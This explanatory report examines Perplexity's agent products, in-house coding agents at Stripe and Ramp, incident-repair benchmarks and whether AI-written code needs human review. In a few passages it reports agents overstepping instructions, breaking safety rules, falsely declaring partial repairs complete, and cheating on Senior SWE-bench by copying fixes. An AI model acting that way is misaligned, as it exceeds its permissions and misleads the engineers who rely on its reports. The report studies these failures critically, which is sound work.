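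| Models | Model-agnostic, with no model named | Claude Opus 5.5 by default, with a choice of others |
| Output | Not reported | Reports, pull requests and configuration changes |
| Users | Perplexity's engineers | Individual subscribers to the Max plan |
| Price | None reported | Included in Max, at $200 a month or $2,000 a year, with usage limited by credits |

The engineering uses of Teammates closely match the leaked announcement. Perplexity's documentation lists investigating issues across GitHub, Datadog and the task tracker Linear as one use. According to the Free Press Journal, the sample jobs for Teammates include an on-call engineer that investigates alerts and opens requests for fixes. Perplexity's release notes describe Teammates as agents that "own ongoing work", similar to the announcement's phrase about owning projects.

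But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because other companies were releasing similar agents that autumn. The Free Press Journal compares Teammates with Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September, and with Anthropic's Duet, which followed in October. Almost any company describing such a product would write about owning, investigating and monitoring. The name is more distinctive, but "teammate" is an ordinary word for a colleague. Perplexity's November release notes use it that way when they refer to "you and your teammates" in a passage on shared projects.

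Letting users choose a model is also weak evidence that one Perplexity product grew out of another, because nearly all of the company's main products offer models from several makers. According to Sugue, agents that a teammate starts use the same model as the teammate unless the user specifies otherwise. By default, then, a team of these agents runs entirely on Claude, which is closer to Claude Code than to the system of specialised models with which Perplexity launched Computer in February.

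Unlike Teammate, Teammates is a general product, and most of its sample jobs have nothing to do with software. Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks* describes it as built on Computer, but it is unclear what Teammate was built on. The two also have different users. Companies buy coding tools for whole engineering departments, but Perplexity did not include its business plans in the Teammates launch by default. The two could still be connected, since Perplexity could have started with a tool for engineers and then widened it.

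The launch articles by Sugue, Engadget and the Free Press Journal do not mention the July report, and neither do Perplexity's release notes. This is only weak evidence against a link, because a company that had declined to comment on a leak would have little reason to bring it up at a launch, and short launch articles often leave out a product's history. A direct statement from Perplexity or one of its engineers would settle the question.

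It seems more likely than not that Teammate and Computer have at least partly a common origin. Perplexity already had a working agent system in Computer, and building two separate harnesses for long-running work within about six months would have been wasteful. Even with shared parts, they could be different products. Teammate might still be in use at Perplexity as a separate tool, with access to internal systems and instructions that customers never see.

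If Teammates is the public version of Teammate, Business Insider's unnamed source was right that a release might follow, but Perplexity released it as a general assistant for individuals rather than a rival to Cursor. Its Max plan costs $200 a month. The Free Press Journal reports that Srinivas expects organisations eventually to have hundreds of Teammates working for each person, which would use many credits if each one ran Claude all day. If the two products are separate, Perplexity could still release a dedicated coding tool or keep it for its own engineers. Either way, customers can already get pull requests from Perplexity's agents, and the company tells them to expect work that is ready for their review.

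## How in-house coding agents work: reports from other companies

Perplexity has not published Teammate's design, but other companies have described in-house agents that do some of the jobs mentioned in the leaked announcement. The designs of these agents have a lot in common. The payments company Stripe and the financial technology company Ramp have published two of the fullest accounts. Stripe's agents, called Minions, mostly take on single, well-defined tasks. Ramp's agent, Inspect, also helps monitor a live product, so it is probably the closer match to Teammate.

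Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week written entirely by Minions, its unattended coding agents, according to Part 2 of Stripe's *Minions*. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, AI coding assistance helped create more than 57,000 other pull requests in March 2026. At 1,300 a week, Minions would contribute fewer than 6,000 a month, so even at Stripe, unattended agents account for only a small part of the pull requests that involve AI.

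Inspect's share of pull requests at Ramp has grown quickly. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* gave the share as 30% in January 2026. Workman's *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (2026) put it at over half by 19 February. The latest figure, 75% of merged pull requests, comes from an undated customer story, Linear's *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*. Workman says in one place that Inspect "writes" the pull requests and in another that it starts them, so engineers may have finished some of them by hand.

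### From a request to a pull request

Stripe's engineers usually start a minion by tagging it in a Slack conversation, and it receives the whole conversation, including any links. Other internal software can also suggest jobs. For example, when Stripe's systems detect a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, they open a ticket with a button that sends a minion to fix it (Stripe's *Minions*, Part 1). Ramp's staff can start Inspect from Slack, a web page or a browser extension, which lets a designer click on the part of a page they want to change.

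Each job then gets a sandbox. Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code, so setting up a sandbox from scratch would be slow. Stripe instead keeps a pool of machines with recent copies of the code already loaded, and a minion gets one in about ten seconds. Every 30 minutes, Ramp copies its code, installs the other software the code needs, and saves a snapshot of the disk. A new session starts from the latest snapshot and fetches only what has changed since.

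The companies also differ in what they let the agent access. The machines that run Stripe's Minions can't reach live services, real customer data or the open internet, so Stripe lets Minions run commands without asking permission. Ramp explains in *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* that it connects Inspect to Datadog and Sentry, which collect logs and error reports from live software. Inspect can therefore investigate faults that customers are experiencing without logging in to the live system, but it can also see more of the company's data.

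Next, the agent gathers context. Before a minion's model starts, Stripe's software fetches the contents of links in the request that look useful. The minion can then call tools that search the code, read internal documents or look up a ticket. Stripe has nearly 500 such tools, but gives a minion only a small set by default because it has found that agents work better with fewer. Stripe also limits written guidance. Most rules apply to one directory and load only when the agent enters it, since the full set of rules for such a large codebase would fill the model's context before it started work.

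Minions plan, edit and test in the same kind of loop that fixed the online shop's page count, but Stripe's engineers also write a "blueprint", a sequence in which some steps hand control to the model and others run ordinary code. For example, the model implements the task, while ordinary code runs the linters, which are programs that look for style errors and common mistakes. This ensures that the linters always run, since a model might skip them.

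For visible changes, Inspect can also open the application in a real browser and take screenshots before and after the edit. In the shop, it could click through to the third page and check whether the last five products appear. That would catch the original bug even if nobody had written a test for it.

Stripe runs the quickest automated checks first, a selection of linters that takes under five seconds. It then picks the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failures have a ready-made correction, which Stripe's system applies without using the model. The minion gets one chance to fix the rest. If tests still fail in the second round, an engineer takes over. Stripe limits the rounds because each one takes time and costs money, and it reasons that extra rounds achieve less and less.

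A change can pass every test and still not be what the engineer asked for. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes an AI judge that compares the finished change with the original request. The judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions. After a veto, the agent corrects itself about half the time. Spotify had not yet tested the judge's accuracy, so it may have vetoed good changes or let bad ones through.

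The last step is human review. At Stripe, the engineer who requested the change looks at it, opens the pull request if it seems good, and asks another engineer to review it, so two people normally look at code that neither of them wrote. This is far from Yarats's idea that engineers should stop looking at code, but there is pressure in that direction. According to Linear, the bottleneck at Ramp has moved from writing code to reviewing it.

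### Monitoring a live service

Alex Levinson, an engineer at Ramp, has described using Inspect to maintain Ramp Sheets, the company's spreadsheet product. The team first had an agent test the product every night. The agent found several real bugs a day and proposed fixes. But it read the same files and ran the same tests each time, so it missed faults that appeared only in unusual circumstances.

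The team then used monitors, rules that trigger an alert when, say, errors rise above a set level. Whenever an engineer merges a change, an agent reads it and writes monitors for the new code. If a monitor fires, Datadog starts another agent, which decides whether the problem is real. If it is, the agent reproduces the fault in its sandbox, writes a fix and notifies the team on Slack. If it isn't, the agent adjusts the monitor or deletes it.

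Within a few weeks, Ramp Sheets went from ten monitors to more than a thousand, or one for every 75 lines of code. In the first week it found 40 real bugs, each within minutes of a user running into it. In one case, a user uploaded a spreadsheet with an unusual kind of embedded image that the code could not handle, and the agent had a fix ready moments later.

Most of the early alerts were false, however, so Levinson's team added the step of deciding whether a problem is real. He doesn't say how many alerts were false or how many of the 40 fixes engineers accepted. Letting an agent delete alerts is also risky, since it might delete a correct one. Levinson advises teams to keep some monitors they wrote themselves, because the generated ones are not reliable enough to use alone.

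Ordinary software does the constant monitoring here, and a model runs only after a merge or an alert. This is the cheaper of the two designs that Teammate might use.

### What longer jobs require

An agent that works over several days has to save its state somewhere outside the model. Ramp's system simply uses the monitor's description. When an agent writes a fix, it adds a link to the pull request there. If the same alert fires again, the next agent sees the link and stops, so repeated alerts about one fault don't produce competing fixes.

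Saved state also lets an agent stop and resume later. A speaker in Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp engineers describes an agent that was trying to make some software faster. After each change went live, the agent scheduled itself to run again a day later, when there would be real data on the effect. It repeated this for days. Of these examples, this is probably the closest to an agent owning a project, although a person still chose the goal.

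Memory is slightly different because it carries lessons from one job to the next. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Sachin Malhotra describes an agent that responds when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. After each incident, the agent adds to a file what happened, the cause, the fix and anything else worth remembering. It reads this file at the start of every investigation. If a pattern keeps recurring, the team moves it into a longer set of instructions. One set is 617 lines long and covers a single class of bug.

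Parallel agents save time when a problem has several possible causes. In Malhotra's system, a central agent assigns others to check things such as the logs, recent code changes and the state of the servers, then combines their findings into one report. Inspect can also start additional sessions. During one nightly test, it found that the product sometimes marked a spreadsheet as finished a few seconds before the new version could be read. It started a second session to fix the bug while the first wrote its report.

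The system also needs rules for when to involve a person. Malhotra's example is to alert the engineer on duty if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes, unless someone is known to be releasing new code at the time. Anything less serious goes into the file for later. Stripe's limit of two test rounds is another such rule.

Malhotra reports that half of the agent's first analyses arrive within about 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest have identified the cause in four minutes or less. He admits that the first analysis is sometimes wrong but does not report how often. The agent usually proposes a fix for an engineer to approve, although he has given a separate agent permission to turn new features up or down for live traffic.

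Agents that act on live systems also need a way to undo their mistakes. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on running cloud software, describes STRATUS, an agent system that can return a service to its last safe state if a repair fails. On two benchmarks, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Reversing changes is harder outside a benchmark, where some actions, such as emailing customers, can't be undone.

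### How errors compound

These checks matter more as jobs get longer. Without them, a job of 100 independent steps that are each 99% reliable succeeds about 37% of the time. If checks catch and repair four in five errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

The agent could then do a job five times as long with the same chance of success as before, because 0.998⁵⁰⁰ is also about 0.37. The result depends heavily on the share of errors the checks repair. If they repaired only half, the 100-step job would succeed about 61% of the time. For it to succeed 95% of the time, they would have to repair about 19 in 20. Spotify's agent recovered from about half of its judge's vetoes, but that figure can't be used directly in the formula because the vetoes applied to whole sessions rather than individual steps.

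If checks lead the agent to fix four in five errors, 18% of the jobs still fail. In some of these, a check finds an error that the agent can't fix, so the work goes back to an engineer, as it does at Stripe. In the others, the checks miss the error and the work looks finished, so a human reviewer is needed to catch it.

Real errors are often correlated. If an agent misunderstands the request at the start, it may write the wrong code and then write tests based on the same misunderstanding. Checks from another source, such as existing tests or a judge that reads the original request, are more likely to catch this kind of mistake.

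### Why companies build their own

Stripe buys Cursor and Claude Code for work that its engineers supervise, but it built Minions to work unsupervised. It had good reason to expect that a general tool would struggle with its code, much of which relies on libraries that exist only at Stripe and that models have not seen in training. A custom harness could also use the test systems and development machines that the company had spent years building for its human engineers.

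Ramp gives a similar reason. Its engineers know which systems Inspect must connect to and how the company's logs are laid out, so they could build for that one case. Control is another motive. LiteLLM, which makes software for working with many models, considered Cursor and Anthropic's agent platform before building its own agent. It found that Cursor's agents did not keep memory between sessions and that Anthropic's platform did not let LiteLLM swap models freely.

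Building an in-house agent can also take little work, because neither Stripe nor Ramp wrote the core agent from scratch. Stripe adapted goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, in late 2024, before Claude Code existed. Ramp runs another open-source agent, OpenCode. A Ramp engineer told Workman that the first version took a few days, while Linear says three people built it in two weeks. The companies mostly built the systems around the agent, including its sandboxes, tools and checks. If Teammate is similar, a small team could have built it in a few weeks.

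Companies can now buy much of what in-house agents do, which weakens the case for building one. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) announced in May that Devin could watch for alerts, investigate them and propose a fix. Malhotra's team offers a free kit for setting up an on-call agent like Anthropic's, although using it requires a paid Claude plan. A company deciding whether to build has to weigh a closer fit with its own systems against the cost of maintaining the tool for years, which none of these accounts gives. Perplexity has another reason to build, because it can sell parts of what it makes to customers, as it has done with Computer.

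### Why company reports favour successes

The companies that publish these accounts usually want something from their readers. Stripe's two posts end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Modal, which employs Workman, runs the sandboxes for Inspect, and Linear sells Ramp its project-tracking software. A company whose agent went unused would have little reason to write about it, so the published cases are not a fair sample of attempts.

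The figures have a similar bias. Stripe and Ramp count merged pull requests, which are only the ones that an engineer accepted. Stripe's 1,300 a week might come from 1,500 attempts or from 5,000, and engineers' time would be much better spent in the first case. Ramp encourages staff to run several versions of a request and keep the one that works, so it may discard many attempts. Counting pull requests also gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new payment system.

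*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found the same problem in reports on agents that run cloud services. Every such report came from the company that had built the agent, and nobody had independently repeated the results. According to these reports, KRCA cut the time needed to diagnose faults by 77.3% over six months, and XiHe helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year.

### OpenAI's success rates

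OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) is more useful than most company reports because it includes the failures. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied even more by type of task.

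| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates for broader categories, including 58% for analysis and 43% for work on research infrastructure.

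Of Teammate's three jobs, monitoring fares best in these figures. Investigation is perhaps closest to analysis, and owning a project would include much of the coding work at the bottom of the table. The match is loose, though, because a training run is a single process with well-understood measurements, while an online shop can fail in ways that no one has thought to measure.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give agents. If they learned to choose tasks that suited the agents, the success rate would rise even if the model didn't improve. The rate could also fall, since people who trust a tool more tend to give it harder work. TechRadar also reports that agents needed close supervision because work that looked complete could contain serious mistakes. The 25% for serving code is fairly believable because OpenAI sells coding agents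 and so has little reason to understate their abilities.

### Tests on broken services

Scores on fault-finding benchmarks vary widely depending on the task. In *RCA Bench*, a test by the monitoring software vendor Edge Delta, agents try to identify the code change that caused an incident. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 108 trials. Edge Delta's *Noise Bench* tests whether an agent can tell real incidents from false alerts, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 96% of trials. But in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, where an agent must identify the parts of a system responsible for a recorded failure, the best score was 56.2%.

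None of these tests requires the agent to repair anything. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest test that does. It set up three working applications, including an imitation of Slack with 47 components, and broke them in 20 ways. An agent had an hour to find and repair the fault while simulated users kept sending requests. The agent could read logs and measurements but had only limited permission to change things.

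After the agent finished, the researchers' software checked whether the service was healthy under three more minutes of traffic. It also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted. It failed any agent that had damaged data or changed something outside the permitted scope. The agent's written diagnosis did not count towards the score.

Across 3,000 trials with ten combinations of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored highest, at 64.3%. Averaged over all its reasoning settings, it scored 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code with 54%. Small differences between models mean little, because each combination attempted a task only three times at each setting and 13 of the 20 tasks used the Slack imitation. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

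Agents typically took their first correct action within about three minutes. In 55% of the trials with usable records, they carried out every action in the researchers' solution, yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of jobs was still clearing. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting that had already been fixed.

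On tasks with several faults, agents also declared 549 of their 595 partial repairs complete, so an engineer who approved these repairs from the agent's summary alone would have accepted a lot of unfinished work. More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

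*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to continuous monitoring. In most benchmarks, the agent is told that something is wrong and gets one fault at a time. On one of these, *SREGym* (2026), the best agents diagnosed 72.6% of faults and fixed 78.5% across 90 failure scenarios. In *SRE-Marathon*, the researchers introduce about 60 faults in an hour without telling the agent, usually with about six active at once. They run the agent every two minutes with its saved notes and the full list of alerts.

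For each fault, an agent can earn a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for finding the cause, and a third for repairing it before the researchers remove it, which they do after four to twelve minutes. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It linked 77.5% of faults to their alerts and found the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. A simple rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had touched the system.

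Current agents could score higher than this, because Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep each run under $8. The full test also had 60 faults in an hour, which few services experience. In shorter runs with only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. In one full run, Claude Code found the broken service but tried three other repairs before the right one, which came too late to count.

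## Whether engineers can stop reading code: experiments and code studies

Yarats's idea that engineers should stop looking at code is less reckless than it sounds. Programmers already depend on a lot of code they never read. Hardly anyone inspects the machine instructions a compiler produces, for instance, because compilers make few mistakes. By the same reasoning, people don't need to read an agent's code if automated checks catch what a reader would have caught. The checks only have to do as well as an engineer with a dozen pull requests waiting, and they run in full on every change.

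The comparison with compilers is not quite fair, though, because a compiler starts from a program whose exact meaning determines the right result, while an agent starts from a request in ordinary language, which leaves out cases like the online shop's blank third page. Someone reading the code may notice such a gap even if nobody wrote a test for it. Readers also consider whether the next person will be able to change the code, which ordinary tests do not measure. So Yarats is right only if few serious faults pass the checks and unread code stays workable as it grows.

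### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

The best-documented attempt to work this way is OpenAI's. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

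A million lines of code in five months is about 6,600 lines a day. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would have taken three engineers more than seven hours a day each, weekends included. The team therefore made human review optional and had agents do nearly all the reviewing. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the change until none of them objects.

The team also turned many of its preferences into automated checks. The program has fixed layers, and custom linters and structural tests reject any code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. The linters' error messages go straight into the agent's context and include instructions for fixing the code. Codex can start its own copy of the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs. Engineers can therefore ask for a measurable result, such as a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds,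 without looking at how Codex achieves it.

People still decided what to build, turned users' feedback into conditions a change had to meet, and judged the results. When Codex got stuck, they worked out which tool or instruction it lacked and had Codex add it. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", because Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. They later wrote rules for good code and scheduled agents to find violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, so the team had not entirely stopped looking at code.

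Lopopolo's account is good evidence that a few engineers can build a working product without reading most of its code. But it doesn't report how many faults reached users, and OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells Codex. Many of the users were colleagues, for whom a broken page is mostly a nuisance. Lopopolo warns that the method depends heavily on this repository's tools and structure, and that the team does not know how coherent the design will remain over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, suggests that a good harness should direct people's input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

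### Trials of working with and without AI

A direct test would randomly assign code changes to either human review or automated checks alone, then count the faults customers encountered in each group. The best-known trials of AI coding tools instead compare how long developers take with and without AI. That time includes reading and correcting the tool's output, so the trials are relevant to how long review takes but not to what happens without it.

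METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the most discussed experiment in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or banned AI on each task. One participant wrote on domenic.me about working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers used AI tools from February to June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

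A larger follow-up began in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more), and both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they were assigned to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Working time was also hard to measure,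 since a developer who starts an agent and turns to another task has no obvious number of hours to report.

For these reasons, METR thinks the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than its estimates, and it is changing the design of its study. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments or give every developer the same fixed tasks. In the meantime, METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their own speed before.

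### Projects that adopted Cursor

Trials of single tasks cannot show what happens to a project over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The study matched these repositories with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file and compared how the two groups changed over the same period.

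In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared by the third month. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity, which increases with the number of branches and decisions in a program, rose by about 42%. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings also made most of the changes, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

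Much of this increase came from the projects getting bigger. When He and colleagues allowed for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than expected. They also found that complexity slows later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and used Cursor less after the first weeks.

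The typical project in the study was also small, with a median of three contributors. The researchers did not know which models people used, and nearly all the data come from before agents like Claude Code were common. A team that automatically blocked any change with a new static analysis warning would not have had that 30% increase, so this part of the result supports stricter checks as much as it supports having people read the code.

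More recent data come from a study of more than 700 firms, which Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes by quoting Ars Technica. After the firms introduced coding agents, developers produced 30% more lines and 23% more pull requests, but the rate at which they finished features and other tracked work did not change significantly. The time between submitting a pull request and merging it grew by 49%, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each one.

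This is the best economic argument for Yarats's position, since reading code seems to take up most of the time that agents save. But the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes also nearly doubled. Some of those requests were surely about style, and others about faults that would otherwise have been merged. A firm that stopped reading code would save time, but it would also merge code with both kinds of problem. AI reviewers had not yet taken over the job. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used them in some form, but they wrote only 23% of the review comments.

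### Patches that pass their tests

If tests caught everything a reader would, experts would accept nearly every change that passed them. METR (2026) checked this with patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and grades each patch by running tests. METR paid four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 of the AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers came from the well-known Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

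The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this acceptance rate as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

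Some of the rejections were for verbose code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which a customer would never notice. Others were for patches that passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and only these count against relying on tests. The conditions were artificial in ways that both hurt and helped the agents. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a person would normally revise a rejected patch. But METR also told the maintainers not to penalize patches for lacking their own tests.

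The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Across the Anthropic models it covered, problems shifted somewhat from failed tests to code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. The finding that half of passing patches were unacceptable may not hold for today's models.

Newer models do better but fall well short of reviewers' standards on hard tasks. In June 2026, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presented a benchmark on which a patch scores nothing if it has a flaw that would make a maintainer block it. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has some interest in which models score well. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* includes Senior SWE-bench, which requires solutions to be correct and in good taste. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, ahead of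 GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%.

Snorkel AI dropped five tasks from the Senior SWE-bench score because agents were cheating, for example by copying the fix from a newer release of the same software. Someone who read the change would have a fair chance of noticing this, but a test that only checks the program's behaviour would pass it. Tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI points out, so some failures on such benchmarks do not mean the agent's code was wrong.

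### Agents building on their own code

Testing whether unread code stays workable requires more than a single patch. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times. The agents saw each new specification but never the tests. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rework much of it at the second stage.

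The researchers measured decay in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already too complicated, meaning they have more than 10 independent paths. A function's complexity is *C* × √*L*, where *C* is the number of independent paths through it and *L* is its length in lines.

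Suppose a program has ten short functions, each with three paths and nine lines, and one long function with 12 paths and 100 lines. Each function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. The short ones weigh 3 × 3 = 9 each, or 90 together, and the long one weighs 12 × 10 = 120. Erosion is the long function's share of the total weight, 120 ÷ 210, or 57%. If an agent keeps adding special cases to the long function, erosion rises even though every test may still pass.

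Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python repositories, the agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Telling agents to write clean code made their initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model completed a whole problem.

Newer models have changed this less than one might expect. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes 32 stages (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. At the highest reasoning effort, its code is half as verbose but slightly more eroded. The pass mark is very strict, because one failed test from an early stage fails every later stage until the agent fixes the problem. GPT-6 Astra passes 69% of stages if only the main functions of each stage count.

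This decay may not matter if ugly code doesn't hinder agents. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), the newest benchmark of this kind, tests this directly. It uses 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from code it had written itself. The task, the model and the hidden tests stayed the same, so a consistent difference would come from the inherited code.

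One study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code. If the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Nearly all of that loss came from faults left over from earlier tasks. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test when the next task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent split input into lines incorrectly and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, it reused the faulty logic and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

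The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. Agents then succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also found no sign that larger or more complex changes made the next task fail more often.

This is the strongest evidence for Yarats's position. If unread code passes good enough tests, an agent can apparently build on it as well as on code by human developers. But the agents passed the tests only about a third of the time, and they could not see those tests. A company can check code only against the tests that its engineers and agents thought to write, not against a hidden set of correct ones.

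The benchmark is also small. Its typical project has about 1,700 lines, a typical change is 17 lines, and each sequence stops after three changes. Orlanski and colleagues followed programs for up to eight stages and found that the last stage cost more than twice as much as the first, on average, though part of that increase must come from having more code to deal with. Neither benchmark covers anything close to the years that Lopopolo says his team cannot yet judge.

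### Five faults in a thousand changes

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, 5% of them are faulty, and automated checks catch 90% of the faulty ones. The checks stop 45 of the 50 faulty changes and miss five. Whether people should read the code depends on how many faulty changes the checks miss, how many of those a reader would find, and how much harm each would do.

If reading a change takes 20 minutes and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, reading all 1,000 changes costs about $33,000. If readers find 60% of the remaining faults, they catch three, at about $11,000 each. The cost per fault depends heavily on the quality of the checks.

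| Faults the checks catch | Faults that get through | Faults readers then find | Cost of reading per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 15 | $2,200 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | $11,000 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.3 | $111,000 |

With checks that catch 90% of faults, finding one of the remaining faults by reading code costs $11,000. That is worth paying if the fault would charge customers twice, but not if it is a misspelt banner. Most companies have both kinds of code, so they can read only the changes where a fault would be expensive. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes affect payments, where a fault costs $50,000, and a fault anywhere else costs $1,000. Reading every change would cost $33,000 and prevent about $17,700 of damage. Reading only the payment changes would cost $3,300 and prevent $15,000.

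The 5% is an assumption, and it may be optimistic for unsupervised work. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, even the best combination of system and model failed the hidden tests on nearly half of its first changes, after running whatever checks it chose. If agents also let a company make ten times as many changes and the percentages stay the same, 50 faults get through instead of five.

A single fault can also be far more serious than the average one. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written any of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change its database, which held users' email addresses, private messages and more than a million login tokens. With a token, anyone could have posted as the agent it belonged to. The site worked as intended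 for ordinary visitors, but its database lacked rules limiting who could see which records.

An engineer who knew that kind of database would probably have noticed the missing rules, and an ordinary security scan might well have found them too. The case clearly shows the risk of releasing AI-written code without either human review or good checks, but it doesn't show whether good checks alone would be enough.

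### Readers miss faults too

People who want to drop human review can fairly reply that it was never very reliable. At any company that requires review, every bug that reached customers had passed it. METR's maintainers, experts on their own projects, rejected nearly a third of the human patches that those projects had accepted, so whether a change is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. Reviewers now also have more to read. If they found only 20% of the remaining faults in the example, rather than 60%, finding each one would cost $33,000.

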